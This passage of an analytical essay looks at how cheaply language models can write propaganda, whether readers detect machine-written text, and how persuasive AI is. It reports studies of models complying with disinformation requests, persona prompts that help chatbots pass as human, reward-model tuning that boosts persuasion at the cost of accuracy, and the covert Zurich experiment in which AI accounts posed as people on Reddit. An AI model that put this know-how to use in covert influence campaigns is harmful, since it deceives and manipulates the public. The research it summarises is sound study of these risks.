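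A propagandist doesn't need the best model to write a tweet, and the price of a given level of ability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI now charges 50 cents per million output tokens for the small GPT-6 Luna, which makes a post 120 times cheaper than it was with GPT-4.

Developers don't fully control these prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek charged 66 cents per million output tokens for its V4 Flash model at off-peak times in September 2026, according to its *Models & Pricing*. Doubleword, another company that runs the model, was charging 18 cents.

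Musser counted only the tokens in the post itself, but providers also charge for the instructions. Five hundred tokens of instructions would add $0.004 to a post from GPT-6.2 Astra, more than the post itself costs, and $0.00005 to one from GPT-6 Luna. Including instructions, 10 million unchecked posts would cost about $56,000 from Astra and $700 from Luna. People would charge $4.4 million to write them, based on Musser's average.

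These price cuts hardly matter to an operation that checks every post, because the person doing the checking was already its main expense. Setting the running cost to zero in Musser's formula lowers the average break-even point from about 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and raises the saving on 10 million posts at p = 0.75 from about $3.1 million to $3.2 million.

Reliability has probably changed the calculation more, though p is harder to look up than a price. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models on requests for fake British news articles, account profiles, posts and replies. Most of the models broadly complied, including with requests for false voting information about particular places. For almost all the models released since 2022, readers failed to recognise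 the output as machine-written more than half the time.

That is not quite a measurement of p, because a post can pass as human and still fail to make the operator's point, while a stilted one may be good enough to flood a hashtag. A refusal also counts as an unusable output, so a highly capable model can have a low p if its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. Still, a p of one half would be twice Musser's break-even point, and those models are now more than two years old. For a short post on a familiar subject, from a current model that does not refuse, a p close to 1 seems a fair guess.

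Language models are less dependable on longer, more open-ended work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3 per cent on a test of operating a computer but 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of whole freelance projects. An operator could reasonably trust such a model to write a comment unsupervised, but letting it run an entire campaign would be much riskier.

### What the estimate leaves out

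Musser's figures apply to short social media posts. The formula works for articles too, but p has to be estimated again for each task, and a model that writes good tweets may write poor articles. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote 18 propaganda articles and 16 of them stuck to the intended argument.

In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, two cheap models generated false news articles for about a tenth of a cent each. PeaceData paid some of its freelancers $100 an article, about 100,000 times as much. As with tweets, though, reading an article costs more than generating it. An editor paid $4 an hour who spends ten minutes on each article adds 67 cents. Outsiders also spend more to check an article than it cost to generate, since an automated fact-check in the same test cost over 20 cents.

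The weakest number is still α, partly because it comes from programmers. It is also weak because Musser's output figures are based on quotas for whole shifts, which include the time staff spent finding something to comment on, switching accounts and posting. A model that only writes doesn't speed up those tasks. If a comment takes six minutes and three of them go on other tasks, a model that wrote perfect text instantly would save only half the labour, which corresponds to an α of 2. Software that operates a computer by itself could take over some of the other tasks, but Musser's estimate does not cover such software.

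The value of a human check also depends on how well the checker knows the language. Checking is fast when the checker can tell at a glance whether a sentence sounds right. PeaceData's staff let "reduse" into a headline, and they would have been poor judges of idiomatic English. For operators like them, a human check removes fewer errors than assumed in the formula. That is a reason to skip the check once the model writes the language better than they do.

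The estimate also leaves out what an operation spends on accounts and distribution. If writing makes up 40 per cent of a budget, cutting its cost by 70 per cent reduces the total by 28 per cent. Musser extends the formula to cover model providers that catch and ban propagandists, but not social media platforms that do the same.

Operators may not make a saving even when one is possible. Musser suggests that a propaganda department whose standing depends on the size of its staff may have little wish to shrink, and that officials who post as part of their ordinary duties have no strong reason to look for something cheaper. Private firms that sell influence campaigns to governments do have a strong reason, because they keep what they save. Musser cites research that found at least $60 million in government contracts with such firms between January 2019 and November 2020. He also questions how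 hard propagandists try to minimise costs. Analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes years before AI-generated images became common in disinformation, which happened only when the tools became easy to use.

Finally, the formula leaves out the value of better writing. If a model produced fluent English for the same price as a clumsy human writer, Musser's method would show no saving. Yet several of the operations that had the most trouble with English were already paying extra for better writing, or risking hiring strangers to get it, so it was worth something to them. Musser acknowledges this and thinks his comparison understates what propagandists gain. The size of the understatement depends on whether people reading the posts notice the difference.

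## Can readers still tell machine-written text from human writing?

PeaceData hired strangers partly because its own staff could not write English like native speakers. A language model solves that problem only if readers don't notice that the text is machine-written. In 2020, Brown and colleagues warned, based on their own experiment, that people had trouble telling GPT-3's articles from real ones.

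### The GPT-3 news quiz

Brown and colleagues had eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each write articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 real newser.com articles. Around 80 Americans per model then took a quiz in which about half the articles were the real ones, rating each on a five-point scale from very likely human to very likely machine, with "I don't know" in the middle. Unlike in OpenAI's GPT-2 test, a program chose the samples, taking whichever of five outputs was closest in length to the real article.

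To check that low scores didn't simply reflect a lack of effort, the researchers also built a deliberately bad control model. It was a small model with increased randomness in its output and none of the example articles that the others received. When participants committed to an answer, they were right 86 per cent of the time about the control, 76 per cent with the smallest GPT-3, between 60 and 68 per cent with the five mid-sized versions, 55 per cent with the 13-billion-parameter version and 52 per cent with the largest. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants also spent longer on each article as the models grew, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. With articles of about 500 words, the scores were 88 per cent for the control and 52 per cent for the largest GPT-3.

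That average covers a wide range. Participants were right only 12 per cent of the time about GPT-3's article on a split in the United Methodist Church, but 61 per cent of the time about one on Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, which drifted into a circular conversation about changing one's mind. An operator who picked the best outputs would have fooled more people than the average article did. But the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines, so a reader with a search engine might have caught invented details that looked natural.

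Readers' scores with GPT-3 were already close to chance. Later models write far better, but they could hardly lower scores on a quiz like this unless readers began to judge machine-written text as human more often than text written by people.

### Why people guess wrong

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, repeated the test with stories, local news and recipes. Each of 780 crowdworkers read five texts. They correctly judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent when it was GPT-3. In the GPT-3 tests, they judged about two-thirds of the texts to be human, although only half were. When they explained their answers, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content, and different workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

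Brief training barely helped. Clark and colleagues gave new groups either written advice, practice examples with the answers explained, or pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Accuracy reached 55 per cent at best, and no method produced a reliable improvement across all three kinds of text.

An influence operation also has to write biographies for its personas. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether people could tell if a person or a language model had written similar text. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read profiles like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, they identified the author correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right made any real difference.

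Readers agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict, so their errors were not random. Many treated grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of a machine, but both were more common in the human profiles. They also treated family stories and the first person as signs of a human, but neither helped tell the two apart. Nonsense and repetition were more common in the machine-written profiles, and a simple rule based on those two cues would have been right 58.8 per cent of the time. Readers noticed these faults when asked to look for them, but their mistaken beliefs about other cues cancelled out the benefit.

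Jakesch and colleagues then used readers' past judgements to select machine-written profiles that people were likely to find human. Readers judged 65.7 per cent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written. The selected profiles were closer to readers' idea of how people write, but the machine's writing hadn't improved. Passing as human is therefore a poor measure of text quality, though the GPT-3 paper treats the two as almost the same.

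### Recent tests point both ways

Most recent studies still find that ordinary readers are close to chance at telling machine-written text from human writing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026, covering text, images and voices. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly above chance. That count slightly understates people's accuracy, because Ramos based the uncertainty on the number of judges, and several studies had very few. In one, two people who read applications for a physical therapy course identified the machine-written ones with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, but the result did not count as clearly above chance because there were only two judges.

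In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of six models. The smallest model had 7 billion parameters, small enough for an operator to run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Switching to a better model therefore does little to help an operator pass off short news items as human-written to casual readers.

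Conversation is a harder test than a short article. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. After five minutes, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

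To test whether more time would expose the machines, the researchers recruited 205 new participants and extended the chats to 15 minutes. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa again 56 per cent of the time. These judges knew that one of the two was a machine and could ask it anything they liked, while most people arguing with a stranger online don't have both advantages.

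Some readers are very good at telling machine-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Four who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as machine-written. They were more or less guessing, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five others, who used chatbots for writing all the time, caught 93 per cent and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong about one article out of 300.

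The same five experts also judged articles that the researchers had paraphrased or asked the model to make more human. By majority vote, they still identified every one as machine-written. They looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than machines, while the inexperienced readers believed the opposite.

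Five people are a small group, but other evidence suggests their result was not a fluke. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues report that 19 annotators averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy in telling human from machine text across 16 collections in nine languages. The human texts were more concrete, more varied and better suited to their culture. An influence operation that poses as local would presumably want all of these qualities.

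### Who is reading, and whether they suspect anything

Differences between the readers and their circumstances can explain these results. Experience matters most, and it seems to come from long use of chatbots, because short courses haven't produced it. *TURING* (2026), a study of how well people identify AI-generated text, found that practice during the test improved accuracy by a negligible 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Russell and colleagues gave their experts no training or feedback, but the experts had read a great deal of machine writing at work and knew its typical features. As more people use chatbots every day, the number of skilled readers should grow.

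But the ability to recognise machine-written text helps only if people use it. Ramos describes a small experiment in which women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had no warning. Almost every detection study warns its participants by asking them whether a machine wrote the text, so even scores near 50 per cent probably overstate how often people notice synthetic text in daily life.

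Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured suspicion indirectly by showing 647 Americans an email and asking what they thought of the sender. Participants who believed AI had written it thought much less of the sender than those who believed a person had. Participants who had no information about its origin gave almost the same ratings as those who believed a person had written it, even though 46 per cent of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. A later experiment had the same result, and in PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* the researchers say they were surprised that heavy users were no more suspicious than anyone else. The people best able to recognise machine writing may therefore miss it in their own inboxes because they aren't looking for it.

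A model's instructions also affect whether it passes as human. GPT-4.5 reached its 73 per cent rate when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that character, its rate fell to 36 per cent, and LLaMa's fell from 56 to 38 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out what that would take. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how well someone has told it what a convincing stranger sounds like. Without such instructions, chatbots tend to be recognisable. In a British experiment this summer with a much newer OpenAI model, 98 to 99 per cent of participants recognised that they were talking to an AI, whether or not it was labelled as one.

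The effect of length is less certain. Ordinary readers found GPT-3's longer articles no easier to spot, and 15 minutes of chat was not enough for people to identify GPT-5. But a longer text gives an expert more material, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. A 20-word comment is probably too short for anyone to tell reliably from its style whether a person or a machine wrote it. The results for inexperienced readers are therefore probably the better guide to the short posts that make up most of an operation's output. An operation that publishes fifty articles under an invented journalist's name runs a much greater risk of detection.

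Old rules of thumb can also fail on new models. One of the five experts caught all of the articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 per cent of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, a model that reasons before it answers. The same expert caught none of the o1-Pro articles written to seem more human, apparently because he or she took informal writing as a sign of a human author. The other four did well. These models are now about two years old, so the experts' scores may not hold for current ones.

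### What passing as human is worth

Machine-written text that passes for human writing could help an influence operation. Readers might give the message more weight if they think a person wrote it, and moderators and targets might be less likely to report it.

The detection results support the idea that text alone would trigger few reports. Moderators also have to read a lot of text, and Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 judgements in a row. Even expert readers would have trouble on a large platform. If one post in a hundred were synthetic, and a moderator did as well on posts as Russell and colleagues' experts did on articles, the moderator would catch 93 of the 100 synthetic posts in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag 396 human-written ones. About four out of five flags would be false. A panel of five would make far fewer mistakes, but at the $2 per text that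 Russell and colleagues paid each reader, checking one article would cost $10.

It is easier to test whether readers give less weight to a message they know came from a machine, because researchers can show everybody the same message and change only the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label crediting an expert AI model, another saw one crediting a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. Reading the message raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

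The labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Support rose about one point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, which could easily be chance. Compared with no label, the difference was a tenth of a point. Given the margin of error, the AI label could still have reduced the effect by up to 1.7 points, or just under a fifth. Among older readers, however, support was about three points lower with the AI label than with the human label.

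Results from other experiments seem to conflict with those of Gallegos and colleagues, but they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured what people thought of the policy before and after reading, while the others measured opinions of the message or its sender. A person can dislike the source, rate the argument poorly and still move a few points towards its position. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than the same arguments with a human label. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) finds that people in the United States and Britain think worse of political contact when they know AI is involved, particularly if the contact's stated purpose is to inform them.

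That distinction may matter less outside an experiment. Participants in these studies have to read the message, but people scrolling through a feed can skip anything that looks machine-made. If an AI label mostly makes people stop reading, these studies will miss most of its effect.

The labels in Gallegos and colleagues' study also described two kinds of expert, but an influence operation more often poses as an ordinary person, such as a worried mother or a disillusioned veteran, whom readers listen to because they think the person is real. Unlike an argument about drug imports, the veteran's war stories can't persuade readers who know that a machine wrote them. Zhu and Molnar's emails are closer to this case, and knowing that AI was involved did real damage to readers' impressions of the sender. Passing as human therefore probably matters a good deal to an operation that builds relationships,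 and rather little to one that circulates arguments.

### A machine or a propagandist

Readers can fail to notice that a text is machine-written and still notice the more important fact that somebody is secretly trying to influence them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated the two in the British experiment mentioned above. They had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which described the position it would argue for and its method, and included an order to hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

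The AI label could hardly have had much effect, because almost all participants already knew they were talking to a machine. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether hiding the machine matters, but it is good evidence that people will change their minds while knowing they are arguing with one. Showing participants the chatbot's instructions, which revealed its intent, halved the effect on their views. It also made them more willing to see the campaign punished, which the AI label alone did not. The researchers can't say which part of the disclosure mattered. Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the instruction to conceal its aim may have bothered them most. The researchers had also chosen policies on which people were easy to persuade.

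An influence operation has to hide its sponsor and purpose, and human writers have always been able to do that. Nobody could have told from the prose of PeaceData's freelancers that Russians were paying for the work, since the freelancers didn't know either. A language model helps hide the sponsor mainly by removing a foreign writer's mistakes.

Judging whether a story is true is a different skill from judging whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised fake machine-written content as fake 75.1 per cent of the time, but as machine-written only 58.6 per cent of the time. They recognised truthful machine-written content as true 65.8 per cent of the time, but as machine-written only 44.6 per cent of the time. Participants could therefore often reject a false story without knowing whether a machine wrote it. This ability offers some protection against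 lies, but not against an operation that spreads true stories selectively.

Software can identify machine writing far better than casual readers can. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. But detecting machine writing is less useful for finding propaganda than it would have been in 2020, when hardly anyone used AI to write ordinary posts. Nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently used AI to write their own messages.

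## Does better text change more minds?

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues predicted that better machine writing would make harmful activities more effective as well as easier. PeaceData is a reason for doubt, since its freelancers wrote good English and hardly anybody shared their articles. But the number of shares doesn't measure how an article affected its readers. Experiments can measure this because the researchers decide who reads what. They usually report a persuasion effect, which is how much more people who received a message agree with a claim than a control group who didn't.

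### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, began with six articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article that made its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as a guide to style and length. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long.

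In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took the survey. As a control, they first rated one-sentence summaries of four of the topics without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two. Agreement with the summary was 24.4 per cent without an article, 43.5 per cent after a GPT-3 article and 47.4 per cent after the original propaganda. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83 per cent of the 23-point rise produced by the originals.

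Part of the gap arose because two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, not significantly different from the figure for the originals. The researchers also gave GPT-3 better instructions, as a fluent English speaker working for an operation might. They replaced the excerpt with their own plain summary and corrected the English in the example articles, and agreement came to 46.4 per cent. When they used the better instructions and kept only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, five points above the originals.

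That last figure probably overstates how persuasive the machine-written articles were. The researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to measure their success, so some of those articles must have scored well by chance. The comparison included only one article by human propagandists per topic. An operator could get a similar benefit only by testing drafts on readers first, though Goldstein and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing would make this possible.

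Readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as well written as the originals and at least as likely to be by a native English speaker, yet GPT-3's articles persuaded slightly fewer people. The clumsy English of the originals evidently didn't make them much less persuasive. Only 52.4 per cent of readers thought the originals were well written and 38.7 per cent found them trustworthy, but nearly half agreed with the main point afterwards. The choice of topics may have helped. Few Americans probably had a firm opinion on whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for a border wall, so few would have resisted an article that stated it as fact. *Generative propaganda* later ran a similar test on articles that a state-backed site, DC Weekly, had published before and after it adopted AI.

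### Bigger models and single messages

Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to persuade at least as well as GPT-3. In the spring of 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how much a model's size affects how well it persuades, and they reported the results in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They trained 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples, so that any difference would come from the underlying model. These models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The study also included two of the leading commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

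Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the Electoral College. The 25,982 participants read one of these messages, one of ten written by people, or nothing, and then gave their opinion. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's 19.1 points, because it is a shift in average position on a scale, while Goldstein and colleagues' figure is a change in the share of people who agreed.

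Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished. The effect rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm), so going from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion would add no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion. A curve that flattens out at large sizes fitted the data better, and it predicts that a model ten times larger than the biggest in the study would gain less than one point. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

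To find out why model size helped, the researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing the requested side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Message length, readability, and emotional or moral language did not predict persuasiveness either. The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on this measure.

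The larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because fewer of their messages failed. The researchers are cautious about this, since they hadn't planned the analysis and the score may stand in for something they didn't measure. But it fits the GPT-3 experiment, where removing two articles that missed the point closed more than half of the gap with the human originals. If so, an operator who checks every message and discards the failures would probably see even less difference between a small model and a large one. Better writing would then save that operator checking time rather than change more minds.

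### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A conversation, unlike a single message, can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points with either model, although GPT-4.5 is thought to be several times larger.

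| Change | Added persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
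| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The researchers measured scale by computing power. More computing power had a clear benefit among open-weight models that they had trained in the same way, but not among commercial models, whose developers had each done their own post-training. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, yet the gap between them was more than twice the gain from ten times the computing power.

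The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

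Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this method would let people with little computing power build persuasive systems that no developer controls. That is true of the chatbot, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI. It also needed tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after, and a small group of propagandists would find those much harder to get than the computing power.

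Personalisation made little difference, although many people had expected it to be the main danger. The researchers gave models participants' own explanations of their views and, in some conditions, their age, gender and politics, but no method of personalising added as much as one point. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found that GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

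The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points, while an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the simple instruction, and so was deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

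### The cost in accuracy

Many of those claims were wrong. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims as accurate, but the share fell as models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. Overall, the newer version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

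The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive choices would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the effect would be 26.5 points. The system would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, whereas chatbots in the average condition made 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Each conversation would therefore contain between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

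This doesn't show that the falsehoods themselves persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion did not significantly change. The increase was so small that this was a weak test. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many supporting facts quickly seems to run out of accurate ones.

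A later study suggests that people don't notice when claims are false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An honest campaign would lose reputation when somebody checked its inaccurate claims. An influence operation that publishes under invented names has little reputation to lose, so inaccuracy harms it much less.

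### Why comparisons with people disagree

Researchers also disagree about whether machines persuade better than people do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference. The average advantage for language models was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots were clearly more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

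Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments in the second half of 2025 with seven models and 19,145 participants. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, but the comparison with people is weaker on this issue because a technical fault left the advertisement blank. The researchers instead used a figure of 9.7 points from their earlier study, which fell to 5.9 when they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was larger than both figures.

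That earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign material in a very similar setting. It also supplies 8,411 of the 17,422 participants in the meta-analysis, so the two null results are much less independent than they appear.

Newer models may explain the change. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Chen, Kalla and Le credit general advances in AI, but their own ranking doesn't fit that very well. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was usually the least persuasive, even though xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult academic exam. As with the two versions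 of GPT-4o, a developer's post-training may matter more than the model's capability.

The studies also compare different things. In seven of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis, people read a single message, where Hackenburg and colleagues' work on model size would predict a tie. Chen, Kalla and Le compared a video of a minute or less with a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. That comparison may be useful to a campaign, but it doesn't show that the chatbot wrote better arguments, because it may just have had more time to make them.

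The advantage of conversation is not entirely settled either. When Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, models did no better relative to people in interactive chats than in single messages. Adding the type of model and the subject to the analysis produced a large advantage for chats, but the researchers warn that 12 estimates are too few to support so many variables. The same analysis implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

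The findings on facts also conflict. Chen, Kalla and Le reused Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and evidence, and found that it helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative, and conversations with more of this shifted opinion further. Prominent sources and numbers were not associated with larger shifts. The two teams again measured different things, since one counted claims and the other rated how much a conversation relied on evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le also used only two issues, both familiar in American politics, and new facts may persuade people less when they have heard the arguments before.

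The 2026 study of expert persuaders, which covers 18,978 conversations, is the fairest comparison because everyone communicated by text and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person. On political attitudes, AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader reliably outperformed the AI. Current models are therefore better than people at changing political attitudes, at least among strangers who have agreed to a typed conversation.

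### The covert experiment on Reddit

In surveys, participants know they are taking part in research. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to see how AI performed in a real argument, so from November 2024 to March 2025 they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers used models to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. For each discussion, the system generated 16 replies, and another model picked the one to publish.

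The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators disclosed the experiment publicly in April 2025. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the forum bans undisclosed bots. They also objected that the accounts had profiled them and posed as people with particular professions or traumatic experiences. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was no longer publicly available, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

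Reddit allowed the moderators to publish the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). In 43 per cent, the account claimed an identity of its own. In 65 per cent, it appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, and in 75 per cent it cited outside sources. Nearly all the comments disagreed with the other person, but most also conceded something. According to earlier research, most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority. However, Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human replies in the same discussions. They also used a language model to label the comments, and people checked samples of the labels.

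It is much harder to say whether any of this worked. Public reports credit the accounts with 6 to 12 deltas each. A delta is at least a voluntary statement by a real user, outside a paid survey, that a comment changed their view. But people come to this forum prepared to reconsider. A delta doesn't measure the effect on other readers, and nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted. Some users also questioned whether everyone the accounts argued with was human. The published comments don't show which model wrote them or whether it had personal information about the user, so nobody can use them to tell whether the false identities or the profiling made any difference.

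The experiment does show that accounts with invented personal histories could take part in a serious forum for four months and win some arguments. This is closer to what an influence operation does than anything in the survey experiments. In those experiments, tailoring an argument to the listener adds little, but they have hardly tested the effect of choosing a speaker the listener will trust.

### Outside the survey

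Survey participants have less opportunity than ordinary readers to ignore a message, forget it or hear the other side. In the study of expert persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. They conclude that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale than chatbots at the time, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot.

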